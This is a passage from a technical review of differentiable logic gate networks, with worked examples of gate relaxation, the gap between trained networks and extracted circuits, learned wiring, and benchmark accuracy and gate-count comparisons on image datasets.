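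These formulas are smooth, but they contain nothing to train. Each position in the network therefore also holds 16 trainable weights w, one per gate, which the softmax function turns into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₁) + … + exp(w₁₆)).

The position's output g is the average of all 16 formulas, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose AND has probability 0.5, OR 0.3 and XOR 0.2, and the rest are negligible. Then

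g = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.514.

Raising the weight wᵢ changes the output g at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − g), where fᵢ is the value of gate i. The rates are −0.167 for AND, 0.122 for OR and 0.045 for XOR. If a higher output would reduce the error on this example, the training step lowers the weight of AND and raises the other two, with the largest increase for OR.

Petersen and colleagues start from random weights and report that most positions converge to one gate. After training, they keep the most probable gate at each position. If training stopped at the probabilities above, the position would become an AND gate. With inputs rounded to 1 and 0, that gate would return 0, whereas the relaxed version returned 0.514. On MNIST, the conversion reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but deeper networks can lose far more.

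Assuming that inputs are independent adds a second mismatch, because two wires into a gate often depend on the same pixels. If both wires carry the same signal, XOR must return 0, but the formula returns 0.5 at a = b = 0.5.

Petersen and colleagues counted how often each type of gate appeared in a trained four-layer CIFAR-10 network with 12,000 gates per layer. AND, OR and their negations were more common in the first layer than elsewhere. The two middle layers had more gates that only copy or invert one input, which lets a signal skip a layer. XOR and its negation were the most common gates in the last layer, and gates with a constant output were rare in every layer.

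### Sixteen gates, four numbers

A gate's formula follows from its truth table. The inputs are 00 with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), 01 with probability (1 − a)b, 10 with probability a(1 − b) and 11 with probability ab. The formula adds up these probabilities over the rows where the gate outputs 1. A weighted average of gates can therefore be written as

g = (1 − a)(1 − b)·t₀₀ + (1 − a)b·t₀₁ + a(1 − b)·t₁₀ + ab·t₁₁,

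where each t is an expected truth-table entry, the total probability of the gates that output 1 on that row. In the example no gate outputs 1 on 00, so t₀₀ = 0. OR and XOR output 1 on 01 and 10, so t₀₁ = t₁₀ = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. AND and OR output 1 on 11, so t₁₁ = 0.8. The output is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.514, as before.

The 16 probabilities thus affect the network only through the four entries of the averaged truth table. Since the probabilities sum to 1, they have 15 degrees of freedom, 11 of which do not affect the output. For instance, an equal mix of XOR and its negation behaves exactly like an equal mix of True and False, because all four entries are ½ in both.

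*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) drops the 16 weights and trains the four truth-table entries directly. A squashing function keeps each entry between 0 and 1 during training, and each entry is rounded to the nearer bit afterwards. This also removes an error in the original method, which picks the most probable gate. In the paper's example, a position gives probability 0.4 to the gate that copies a, 0.3 to the gate that copies b and 0.3 to OR. The expected truth table is 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1, which is closest to OR, but the original method picks the gate that copies a.

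In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) keep the 16 weights but use the same reduction to save computation. They rewrite the average as c₁ + c₂a + c₃b + c₄ab, where the coefficients in the example above are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.2. This made training up to four times faster, because the program no longer evaluates 16 formulas at every position.

### Circuits deeper than six layers

According to Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, the original method worked well only up to about six layers. The truth-table entries show why. On any given row, exactly eight of the 16 gates output 1. If random starting weights spread the probability widely, all four entries lie near ½, and the position returns about ½ whatever its inputs are. Its sensitivity to a is

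(1 − b)(t₁₀ − t₀₀) + b(t₁₁ − t₀₁),

which is then close to zero. Petersen and colleagues found that the gradient shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.2 of its size at each gate. At 0.15 per gate, about 4 × 10⁻¹³ of it would remain after 15 layers, so the early layers would learn almost nothing.

Residual initialization reduces the vanishing-gradient problem by starting every position with a probability of about 90% on the gate that copies input a. The sensitivity to a is then about 0.9, so about a fifth of the gradient remains after 15 layers. Training replaces the copying gate wherever another gate is more useful. The remaining copying gates are only wires, so a chip-design program removes them when it simplifies the circuit. Without residual initialization, the accuracy of the paper's second-largest CIFAR-10 network fell by almost nine percentage points.

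Rüttgers and colleagues argue that the root cause of vanishing gradients is the 16-weight scheme. Every gate in it has a negated counterpart with the opposite gradient, so the two contributions tend to cancel when the weights are random. The paper's measurements only partly support this. With random starting weights, the gradient fell to about 10⁻³⁴ over 40 layers under the 16-weight scheme. It still fell to 10⁻¹⁶ when they trained the four truth-table entries directly, so they also needed residual initialization. Even with both changes, adding layers beyond a certain depth improved accuracy only slightly.

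*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) also attributes the fading gradients to stacked relaxations. It keeps the architecture unchanged and uses an ordinary neural network to guide the training.

Random wiring causes a separate difficulty with images, because it ignores which pixels are neighbours. Ordinary image networks use convolution, applying one small filter, or kernel, at every position as TTnet does, so that a pattern learned in one place is recognizable everywhere. In the 2024 version, Petersen and colleagues build each kernel as a tree of gates. A tree of depth two reads four bits a₁ to a₄ and computes

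f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄)).

Training determines the three gates, which are the same at every position in the image. The four input bits are still chosen at random, but only from a small window, such as 3 × 3 positions in the outputs of 64 earlier kernels.

After each group of kernels, fixed OR gates merge every 2 × 2 square of bits into one. Training made ones rarer before the merge, which could otherwise have filled the network with ones, and about half the bits after it were ones. Each network has 23 layers, 15 of them trainable, and the largest network has 61 million gates. In the larger networks, a small share of the gates, located at the start, come from hand-designed detectors for edges and curves rather than from training.

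### Learned wiring

Random wiring makes some networks more accurate than others. The accuracy of the smallest convolutional network for MNIST varied by about 0.3 percentage points between runs, so Petersen and colleagues trained several at once and kept the one that did best on held-out images. In tests by Rüttgers and colleagues, using more thresholds per pixel value helped an ordinary convolutional network but not a convolutional LGN. They suspect that random wiring also limits what LGNs can learn from finer inputs.

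The same softmax method can train the wiring. Each gate input has several candidate signals, and during training its value is their average, weighted by the softmax probabilities. If three candidates have values 1, 1 and 0 and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the input is 0.9, the value of a in the worked gate example. After training, each input keeps only its most probable candidate, so the circuit again has two wires per gate.

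Learning the connections between gates is difficult because it requires so many weights. A layer of 8,000 gates has 16,000 inputs. If each input can connect to any of the 8,000 signals from the previous layer, training needs 128 million wire weights but only 128,000 gate weights. Yue and Jha had already trained connections in small networks meant to be interpretable. To train larger networks, Fojcik and colleagues give each input a short random list of candidate signals. With 32 candidates per input, the same layer needs 512,000 wire weights. On MNIST, fixed random wiring consistently did worst, and short lists often did better than full ones, perhaps because having fewer choices reduces overfitting.

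In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) start with nearly equal probabilities for all candidate connections and gradually sharpen them until each input effectively has only one. When training all possible connections, they use the hard choices to compute outputs and the soft ones to compute gradients, a version of the straight-through estimator used for BNNs. They also exclude the constant gates, and training then stayed stable up to ten layers.

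On MNIST, a network with learned wiring and a single layer of 8,000 gates roughly matched a fixed-wiring network of 384,000 gates. The smaller network has no hidden layers. It scores each of the ten classes by counting how many of that class's 800 gates output 1, and each gate reads two input bits.

### Larger tables, memory and a third truth value

A two-input gate is a lookup table with four entries, but many FPGAs are built from tables with six inputs. The original training method cannot train tables that large because it needs a weight for every possible function, and there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) functions of six inputs. A six-input table has 64 entries, so training the entries directly needs only 64 weights.

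Bacellar and colleagues store a real number for each lookup-table entry and use its sign as the bit. Looking up a single entry gives no gradient for the inputs, so they estimate that gradient. The simplest estimate for an input bit is the entry with that bit set to 1 minus the entry with it set to 0, but this uses only a few entries near the current one. Their version compares all pairs of entries that differ in that bit and gives less weight to pairs further from the current input. Gerlach and colleagues found that this approximation degraded in a deeper network with four- and six-input tables.

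LogicNets and TTnet tabulate trained arithmetic units, which limits the functions that some of their tables can contain. A neuron with n inputs can label at most n + 1 points in every possible way, while a table with n inputs can do so for 2ⁿ points. With six inputs, the neuron's limit is 7 points and the table's is 64.

The extra freedom makes memorization easier. The training data may never reach some of a table's entries, which leaves their values undetermined. Bacellar and colleagues add a penalty that makes the output less sensitive to a change in a single input, so an unused entry tends to match its neighbours.

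Gerlach and colleagues write the table as a polynomial. With true as +1 and false as −1, AND of u and v is

−½ + ½u + ½v + ½uv,

and every two-input gate has four such coefficients. They show how much the output depends on each input alone and how much on the combination. During training the polynomial passes through a squashing function, and the coefficients can take any value. Gerlach and colleagues call their scheme the most parameter-efficient possible, but it needs 2ⁿ numbers per table, as many as training the entries directly. They also report that it strongly outperforms the method of Rüttgers and colleagues. That comparison is weak, because they took approximate figures from the earlier paper and did not rerun the method.

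A single four-input lookup table can represent all 65,536 functions of four inputs, whereas a tree of three two-input gates has only 16³ = 4,096 possible settings. For a 16-input kernel, Gerlach and colleagues replaced a tree of 15 two-input gates with a tree of five four-input tables, which cut the trainable parameters from 240 to 80. Accuracy rose slightly in a small network, but training converged more slowly.

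The networks described so far keep no memory between inputs. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) adds memory for translation, where a network reads a sentence word by word. The same gates run at every step and pass stored bits to the next step, as storage elements do in a chip. Anyone analyzing such a network would also have to work out what the stored bits mean.

Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, add a third value, "unknown", so that a network can abstain. The truth table of a two-input gate then has nine rows with three possible outputs each, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates. A softmax over that many is impractical, so each position instead learns the nine coefficients of a polynomial in the inputs a and b, with powers up to a²b². After training, the method evaluates the polynomial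 on the nine rows and rounds each result to false, unknown or true. Each position can represent any ternary gate with fewer trainable numbers than the 16 used in the original binary method.

### How the circuits differ from binarized networks

A binarized neuron always counts matches between its inputs and its weights, and training sets only the weights and threshold. In the original logic gate network (LGN), training sets the operation each gate performs, while the gate's inputs are chosen at random and stay fixed.

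An LGN also holds far more learned bits per gate than a binarized network. The 784-input neuron described earlier holds fewer than 800 learned bits in about 3,900 gates, while the same number of LGN gates holds 15,600, because each gate's choice of function takes four bits. Petersen and colleagues make a similar comparison for single operations, counting about eight gates for each binary weight and its share of the sum. Those eight gates hold a weight with two possible states, while a single trained gate has 16. The extra states are not necessarily useful, however, since many trained gates only copy an input.

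An advantage of dense connections is that a 784-input neuron can respond to the whole image in one layer. A logic-gate network with two-input gates needs at least ten layers before a signal can depend on all 784 pixels, because nine layers can cover at most 512.

Learned wiring makes the two approaches more alike, because much of what weights do in an ordinary network is determine which inputs matter. With fixed wiring, what each gate computes depends heavily on chance, because training can only pick the best function of the two signals randomly assigned to that gate. A different seed pairs different signals, so training on the same data produces a different netlist.

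## The gap between the trained network and the extracted circuit

Gradient descent adjusts a relaxed network, in which every position blends several gates and the wires carry fractions. An analyst reads the circuit extracted from it after training. The discretization gap is the accuracy lost between the network and the circuit. Engineers care about the gap because the chip runs the circuit. It also matters for explanation, because if it is large, the analyst is studying a different function from the one gradient descent improved. A gate can look pointless in the netlist because its position supplied a fraction during training, such as a half, that no single gate can output.

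### Two errors in one gate

In the relaxed network, the position worked through earlier (0.5 AND, 0.3 OR and 0.2 XOR) returned 0.514 for inputs 0.9 and 0.2. That rounds to 1, but the gate extracted from the position returns 0.

Two changes produce this disagreement. Replacing the blend with AND lowers the output from 0.514 to 0.18, and rounding the inputs then lowers it to 0. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, splits the gap of a whole network in the same way. The selection gap is the accuracy lost when each position switches from its blend to its most probable gate. The computation gap is the further loss when those gates receive bits instead of fractions.

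The type of error depends on where the 0.9 came from. If it was a grey pixel, rounding it is a computation error. If it was the output of an earlier blend, the error is a selection error, because choosing single gates upstream would already have turned it into a bit. In networks that encode their inputs as bits, the whole gap is therefore a selection gap. Even when the inputs are exactly 1 and 0, the blend at the example position returns 0.5, because the gates that return 1, OR and XOR, together have half the probability.

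### How disagreements spread and how large they get

In a network with equally wide layers, each wire feeds two gates in the next layer on average. When one input flips, the output of an AND or OR gate changes for only one of the two values of the other input, while the output of an XOR gate always changes. So if zeros and ones are about equally common, one wrong wire causes about one wrong wire in the next layer, and up to two where XOR gates dominate. Errors therefore tend to reach the output, and each layer adds new ones.

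Each class's score is a count of 1,200 output bits, so a few scattered flips rarely change which class wins, but errors in the same direction add up. If all 1,200 outputs of a class behaved like the example position, the relaxed network would give the class a total of about 617 and the circuit would give it 0.

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap for the original training method on eight image collections, using six layers of 64,000 gates. On MNIST, test accuracy fell from 98.33% for the trained network to 98.16% for the extracted circuit. It fell from 52.04% to 50.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.86% to 23.1% on CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the relaxed network and the circuit both scored 100%, so they can agree on every training label and still differ on new images.

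With 256,000 gates per layer, the gap on CIFAR-10 grew as Yousefi and colleagues increased the depth from six layers to twelve. They also measured the entropy of the gate probabilities at each position, which is 0 when one gate has all the probability and highest when all 16 are equally likely. After training, 49.81% of the positions, most of them in the early layers, had higher entropy than the lowest 2.5% of untrained positions, so the choice of gate there was about as uncertain as before training. This qualifies the earlier report by Petersen and colleagues that most positions converge to one gate. It is also a problem for an analyst, because the netlist shows a definite gate at each of these positions, and that gate probably depends more on the random starting weights than on the training images.

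### Noise in the choice of gate

During training, Yousefi and colleagues make each position use one gate at a time, chosen partly at random. For each of the 16 gates, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes the "Gumbel noise" −log(−log u), and adds it to the logarithm of the gate's probability. The position then uses the gate with the highest total, so each gate is chosen with exactly its own probability.

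In the example, the logarithms for AND, OR and XOR are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the noise is 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3, the totals are −0.59, −0.20 and −1.91, and the position acts as an OR gate for that step. Because this choice has no gradient, the program divides the totals by a temperature τ, turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, and computes gradients as if the position had blended the gates in those proportions. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10. A lower temperature gives more weight to the gate with the highest total. After training, the program removes the noise and keeps the most probable gate at each position.

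On CIFAR-10, with twelve layers of 256,000 gates, this cut the gap by 98% and left no position undecided, as measured by entropy. The final circuit scored 57.5% at a temperature of τ = 1, between 56.3% and 57.2% for τ from 0.05 to 0.5, and 48.0% at τ = 2. Training took 4.5 times less time to match the original method's best circuit. But the original method was still improving when it reached its 48-hour computing limit, so some of its gap may have come from unfinished training.

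Yousefi and colleagues credit the noise itself. They show that, averaged over the noise, the training loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus

(π²/12τ²) × (the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the gate weights, scaled by τ).

The second term penalizes sharp curvature, so training should settle where the loss is flat. Small changes to the weights do little harm there, and the paper argues that converting the network to discrete gates also does little harm. The paper's comparison had mixed results. Noise with blended outputs reduced the gap, and using single gates reduced it further.

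### Discrete outputs with soft gradients

Kim disputes this explanation and tested the two ingredients separately. The networks had six layers of 64,000 gates and classified MNIST images with black-and-white pixels, which removes the computation gap. The two gap columns give the gaps in percentage points at temperature 2.0, and the last column gives the worst result across five temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0.

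| Output during training | Noise | Largest gap during training | Final gap | Lowest circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of gates | No | 24 | 0.6 | 97.2% |
| Blend of gates | Yes | 40 | 2.1 | 85.6% |
| Single gate | No | 0 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Single gate | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 51.0% |

Noise alone made the gap larger. Single gates removed the gap with or without noise, apart from a brief difference of about one point. Kim also points out that the curvature argument assumes a blended output, while the method that worked best for Yousefi and colleagues outputs a single gate.

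In the noiseless single-gate method, the example position always outputs what AND returns. On inputs 1 and 0 that is 0, and the program computes the error from this 0 but computes gradients as if the output had been the blend, 0.5. By the earlier formula pᵢ(fᵢ − g), raising a gate's weight would change the output at a rate of −0.25 for AND, 0.15 for OR and 0.10 for XOR. If the right answer was 1, training lowers AND's weight and raises the other two until, after enough such examples, OR overtakes AND and the position switches to OR. A blended position could have settled at 0.5 instead. Kim calls it hedging when a blend reduces the training error although none of its gates would do so alone.

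Because the temperature affects only the gradients here, it can change during training without opening a gap. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) takes a related approach, using a low temperature for choosing gates and a high one for gradients. On CIFAR-10, this produced a more even mix of gate types than the alternatives it tested. Kim ties the gradient temperature to the average probability of the leading gate across the network. The temperature starts near 3.0, so that all 16 gates receive a share of the gradient, and falls towards 0.5 as that probability rises. This also fixed the method with noise, which had collapsed at low temperatures because a badly chosen gate received nearly all the gradient and so reinforced itself.

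On CIFAR-10, with 128,000 gates per layer and inputs encoded as bits, the blended method at temperature 2.0 had a gap of up to 9 points during training and 0.3 points at the end. Kim's noiseless method with the adaptive temperature had no gap at any time, and its circuits scored at least 57.6%.

The circuits improved because of better gradients, not because the gap was absent. Without the adaptive temperature, the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy was 50.9% for single gates and 50.7% for blends. The blended networks had closed most of their gap by the end of training anyway, at least at six layers.

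### Freezing gates before training ends

A network can also start out relaxed and become discrete in stages, so that the remaining positions adapt to the ones already fixed. The obvious rule is to freeze a position once its leading gate has nearly all the probability. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that this confidence guarantees nothing about the result. (Gerlach also co-wrote the WARP paper discussed earlier.)

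A small example of the proof uses 1,200 positions, each with probability 0.99 on the gate that always returns 0 and 0.01 on the gate that always returns 1. The relaxed outputs add up to 12. Suppose that total minimizes the error. Choosing the most probable gate at every position gives a total of 0, although a circuit with twelve 1-gates would give the optimal total. With 12,000 positions and a probability of 0.999 on the 0-gate, the confidence is higher but the extracted circuit still totals 0 instead of 12. Real training need not end in such an arrangement, but the example shows that high confidence in each gate does not guarantee an accurate circuit.

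The discretization gap compares the circuit with the relaxed network it came from. Gerlach adds the discrete optimality gap, which compares the circuit with the best circuit the same architecture allows. A poor relaxed network could convert perfectly, so that the discretization gap is zero but the discrete optimality gap is large.

Gerlach's method, TaskFreeze, estimates what each conversion would do to the error. After an initial relaxed period, it does the following every 1,000 training steps:

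1. For each unfrozen position, it takes the leading gate and computes how far the output would move if that gate replaced the blend. In the example this is 0.18 − 0.514 = −0.334.
2. It multiplies this by the rate at which the error changes with the output. At a rate of 0.2 the predicted change in error is about −0.07, and at −0.2 it is about +0.07.
3. It averages the prediction over the batch and smooths it over time.
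4. If the smoothed value is negative three times in a row, it freezes the gate.

In one small network, the prediction's rank correlation with the measured change in error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the four convolutional layers, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for entropy. Gerlach also tried replacing the leading gate with whichever gate had the best predicted effect, but this failed. Those gates usually lay far from the blend's current output, and the estimate is reliable only for small moves.

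The table gives the test accuracy of the final circuits on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The compact networks learn their wiring, while the tree networks have fixed random wiring and kernels of seven gates.

| When the gates become discrete | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Tree, small | Tree, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |
| Kim's adaptive temperature | 63.32 | 68.23 | 59.98 | 71.05 |
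| One by one (TaskFreeze) | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| All at once, partway through | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |

TaskFreeze beats conversion after training by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Freezing all the gates at once does about as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from exposing the network to discrete computation early, and that carefully choosing when to freeze each gate adds little. Gerlach reports only circuit accuracy, so we can't tell how much any schedule narrowed the gap. For the small compact network, Kim's method, which is designed to keep the gap at or near zero, produced a worse circuit than conversion after training.

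Rüttgers and colleagues, who train truth-table entries directly, look for the cause elsewhere, in the 16-weight scheme itself.

### What a netlist without a gap specifies

*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) presents a method that uses a single choice for each gate and each of its input wires when computing outputs, so the computation during training exactly matches the final circuit. This does not necessarily mean that the netlist specifies the network completely.

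Anyone who has the netlist, the input encoding and the rule for counting votes and breaking ties can compute the deployed network's output for every possible input. The fractional values used during training don't affect that output once the netlist is fixed.

A measured gap of zero does not prove that the trained network and the extracted circuit behave identically, because they can be equally accurate and still give different outputs. This also applies when gates are chosen at random during training. In a network of 48,000 positions, each with probability 0.99 on its leading gate, about 480 positions use some other gate in any one training step. The circuit used in that step may be as accurate as the extracted one, which has the leading gate at every position, but they are different circuits. The trained network and the extracted circuit are identical by construction only if training uses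 the leading gate everywhere and the inputs are already bits.

If a gap remains, the relaxed network and the circuit compute different functions. For example, a position might return 0.514 in the relaxed network and 0 in the circuit. Tracing how the 0.514 contributed to a class score may explain why gradient descent left that position unchanged, but it can't explain the circuit's decision. Explaining why the deployed system rejected an input requires analysing the circuit.

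Even an exact netlist does not record how training produced it. Once the weights are gone, an AND gate chosen with probability 0.99 looks the same as one that barely beat the alternatives, though a little more training might have replaced the second. The training method also affects which gates appear. In Kim's experiments, XOR and its negation made up about 11% of the gates when training used single gates without noise, and 6 to 8% under the other methods, which favoured gates that copy or invert one input. An analyst who finds many XOR gates in a netlist can work out exactly what they compute, but would have to retrain the network by another method to learn whether the images required them.

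## Accuracy, size and training cost

A circuit with no discretization gap is as accurate as the network it came from, but that network may be inaccurate. Researchers have tested logic gate networks mostly on small images. On CIFAR-10, the best network made only of gates is about ten percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. A 2026 design nearly matches ordinary networks, but it puts integer arithmetic back between the layers.

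### Results on four image collections

The original randomly wired method reached at most 62.14% on CIFAR-10, with 5.12 million gates. In 2024 the convolutional version, LogicTreeNet, reached 86.29% with 61 million gates. Petersen and colleagues compared it with BNNs by estimating how many gates each BNN would need. XNOR-Net, a BNN with the same accuracy, would need about 1.78 billion, or 29 times as many. The most accurate BNNs in their comparison surpass LogicTreeNet, reaching 88.6% with about 4 billion gates and 91% with 87 billion. The truth-table network TTnet reached 70.75% with 189 million gates.

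LogicTreeNet gained 4.8 percentage points of accuracy when it grew from 16 million to 28.9 million gates, but only 1.3 more when it grew to 61 million.

Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026), in *ResoLUT*, reached 95.66% on CIFAR-10 by starting from an ordinary network. Their starting point is a ResNet, a floating-point convolutional network in which each block of layers adds a correction to a running signal called the residual stream. They replace its layers one at a time with four-input lookup tables and train each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces. Each lookup-table layer works in four steps:

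1. Comparators turn the whole numbers in the stream into bits, using a thermometer code.
2. Trees of five lookup tables each read 16 of these bits and return five.
3. A counter adds up the ones from all the trees that serve one output.
4. The layer rescales the count and adds it to the stream.

The tables hold nearly all the learned content but make up less than half of the circuit. By default, each output in the middle layers uses 256 trees, so 1,280 tables send 1,280 bits to a counter. Fojcik and colleagues use an estimate of three gates per table, which puts the tables at about 3,800 gates. At five gates per counted bit, the counter takes about 6,400.

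Two other papers from 2026 use only gates, apart from the final vote count. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* reports 99.38% accuracy on MNIST with 251,000 gate operations, and 72.56% on CIFAR-10. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues) reports 62.46% on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

The last column of the table lists floating-point networks for comparison. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the fully connected ones, known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The others are wide residual networks, a convolutional design from 2016, and their scores are rounded. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and this result uses images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

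| Dataset | Network | Year | Accuracy | Size | Floating-point network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FINN (BNN) | 2017 | 98.86% | 258 million gates | 98.27% (MLP) |
| MNIST | TTnet (truth tables) | 2022 | 98.02% | 360,000 gates | 98.27% (MLP) |
| MNIST | LogicTreeNet-L (LGN) | 2024 | 99.35% | 1.27 million gates | 98.27% (MLP) |
| MNIST | Compact Boolean network (LGN) | 2026 | 99.38% | 251,000 gates | 98.27% (MLP) |
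| CIFAR-10 | BinaryNet (BNN) | 2016 | 88.60% | 4.09 billion gates | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | TTnet (truth tables) | 2022 | 70.75% | 189 million gates | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | LogicTreeNet-G (LGN) | 2024 | 86.29% | 61 million gates | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResoLUT-20 (tables and integer sums) | 2026 | 95.66% | 20 layers | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Flat LGN, random wiring | 2025 | 22.54% | 384,000 gates | 22.77% (MLP) |
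| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional LGN with routing | 2026 | 62.46% | 576 first-layer kernels | 81% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResoLUT-56 (tables and integer sums) | 2026 | 78.87% | 56 layers | 81% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | ResoLUT-56 (tables and integer sums) | 2026 | 53.69% | 56 layers | 68% |

BNNs have done better on full-size ImageNet, where BNext (2022) passed 80% accuracy. But like most accurate BNNs, it uses real-valued arithmetic between its binary layers. Petersen and colleagues exclude such networks from their comparison because floating-point operations take so many gates.

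Gates alone don't explain the low scores. When Brändle and colleagues gave MLPs the same thermometer-coded CIFAR-10 images as a flat LGN, the best MLP scored 49.87% and the LGN 50.88%. Neither network uses convolution, which accounts for much of the accuracy of ordinary image networks. The input encoding can matter as much as the gates. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, reducing each pixel from a grey level to a single bit lowered a medium-sized MLP's score from 88.80% to 78.63% and the LGN's from 88.90% to 78.35%.

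### What a gate count includes

The gate counts in the table follow different counting rules. LogicTreeNet-L for MNIST has about 3.2 million gates during training. Logic synthesis removes the copies, constants and unconnected gates, which leaves 697,758. Counting the 81,920 output bits takes about seven more gates per bit, which brings the total to the published 1.27 million. The counters make up about 45% of the circuit.

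*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* lists 6.2 million operations for what appears to be a retrained version of Petersen and colleagues' network, which makes its own network 24 times smaller. Petersen and colleagues published a count of 1.27 million. Compared with that, the newer network is only about five times smaller, assuming both counts include the final counters.

TTnet's MNIST counts leave out its final linear layer. The BNN counts are probably too high, because Petersen and colleagues allow about eight gates for each binary weight, and about five are enough once the weights are fixed. At five gates per weight, XNOR-Net would still need about 18 times as many gates as LogicTreeNet, instead of 29 times.

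### Two inputs per gate

In a flat LGN with six layers, each output gate depends on at most 64 of the 9,216 bits of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 0.7%, while every neuron in an MLP's first layer is connected to all of them. Gates also lose information. An AND gate that outputs 0 could have received any of three input pairs, and later layers can't determine which one. Only gates that copy or invert an input keep all of that input's information, and they ignore the other input.

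Brändle and colleagues tested how this affects problems with many classes. On ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, an LGN with 256,000 gates per layer came close to an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons for up to 100 classes. With more classes, none of their LGNs matched the MLP, and doubling the layers to 512,000 gates made no significant difference.

They also built an artificial dataset of 784-bit inputs. Each class fixes between 5 and 40 of the bits, and the rest are random. On this dataset, the larger LGN still beat the MLP at 2,000 classes, with only 32 output gates per class. This suggests that the vote count at the end can handle many classes. However, the task suits two-input gates because a few individual bits can be enough to recognize a class, whereas in a photograph a slight movement of the object can change almost every pixel.

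### Extra layers that do not help

More layers would let each output depend on more of the image, but randomly wired LGNs do not become more accurate with depth. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* attributes this to the vanishing gradient described earlier and to the wiring. Residual initialization and straight-through gradients largely fixed the vanishing gradient in the paper's tests, where every layer of a 100-layer network kept receiving sizeable updates, but accuracy still did not improve.

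In a randomly wired network, a gate in an early layer can affect nearly every output. Its gradient is the sum of signals from all those outputs, and these signals may conflict. The paper measures this with gradient purity, the size of the summed signal divided by the sum of the individual sizes. If one output's signal is +0.3 and another's is −0.2, the sum is 0.1 and the sizes add up to 0.5, so the purity is 0.2. Many early gates in the randomly wired network received no usable signal from any output.

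The paper's remedy is an input-anchored network, in which each gate takes one input from the gate at the same position in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. Training selects this image bit from 32 random candidates. Every hidden gate lies on a chain that leads to one output, so each has a purity of 1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 12,000 gates per layer, averaged over five runs.

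| Layers | Gates | Random wiring | Input-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48,000 | 50.56% | 53.59% |
| 10 | 120,000 | 50.51% | 54.25% |
| 50 | 600,000 | 50.16% | 56.12% |
| 100 | 1.2 million | 48.73% | 56.41% |
| 150 | 1.8 million | 47.91% | 56.50% |

Two ablations support the explanation. When gates could also choose their hidden input from 32 candidates, accuracy at 50 layers fell from 56.12% to 55.11%, although some freedom of choice helped slightly at four layers. With neither optimization fix, the input-anchored network still improved with depth, from about 51.1% to 54.0%.

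But the improvement is small for the number of gates. With random wiring, a network of four 128,000-gate layers (512,000 gates in total) scored 57.01%, higher than the 150-layer network with 1.8 million gates. The deepest wide version, with 10.24 million gates, reached only 59.61%, while the smallest LogicTreeNet scored 60.38% with 0.4 million. The LogicTreeNet result is not strictly comparable with the others, because the depth study flattened the images and used no data augmentation. That study also acknowledges in its conclusion that it does not show an advantage at every fixed gate budget.

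In a trained 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates only pass on the value from the previous layer, and 11.4% combine it with a bit of the image. A chain therefore averages about eleven real operations, so a typical output depends on about a dozen image bits, fewer than the 64 possible in a six-layer random network. No hidden result feeds more than one output. The extra depth thus improves accuracy without building the shared, layered features that depth usually provides in ordinary networks.

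### Extra kernels that repeat each other

Park and colleagues studied width instead, in convolutional networks whose kernels are trees of seven gates. They widened the first layer from 128 to 512 kernels and the later layers in proportion, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off. To find out why, they compared the corresponding gates of each pair of kernels in a layer and counted how many of the 28 truth-table entries (four per gate) differed. The average fell from 3.05 at width 128 to 1.86 at width 512. They conclude that many of the added kernels are redundant.

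This measure compares gates but not wires. Two kernels that copy different pixels have a distance of 0, although they carry different information. Since residual initialization starts every gate as a copy, a low average distance may partly mean that training changed few gates.

Their remedy divides the kernels into groups. For each image, a small logic network called the router produces several bits per group and selects the group with the most ones. The diversity of routed and ordinary kernels differed most in the first level of each tree, next to the input, so the final version switches only those gates and shares the rest. Compared with switching whole kernels, this cut the routed layer's parameters by 21 to 32% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.15 points.

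| Network, 576 first-layer kernels | CIFAR-10 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| No routing | 68.56% | 32.40% |
| Random router, never trained | 69.35% | 33.05% |
| Trained router | 70.28% | 34.26% |

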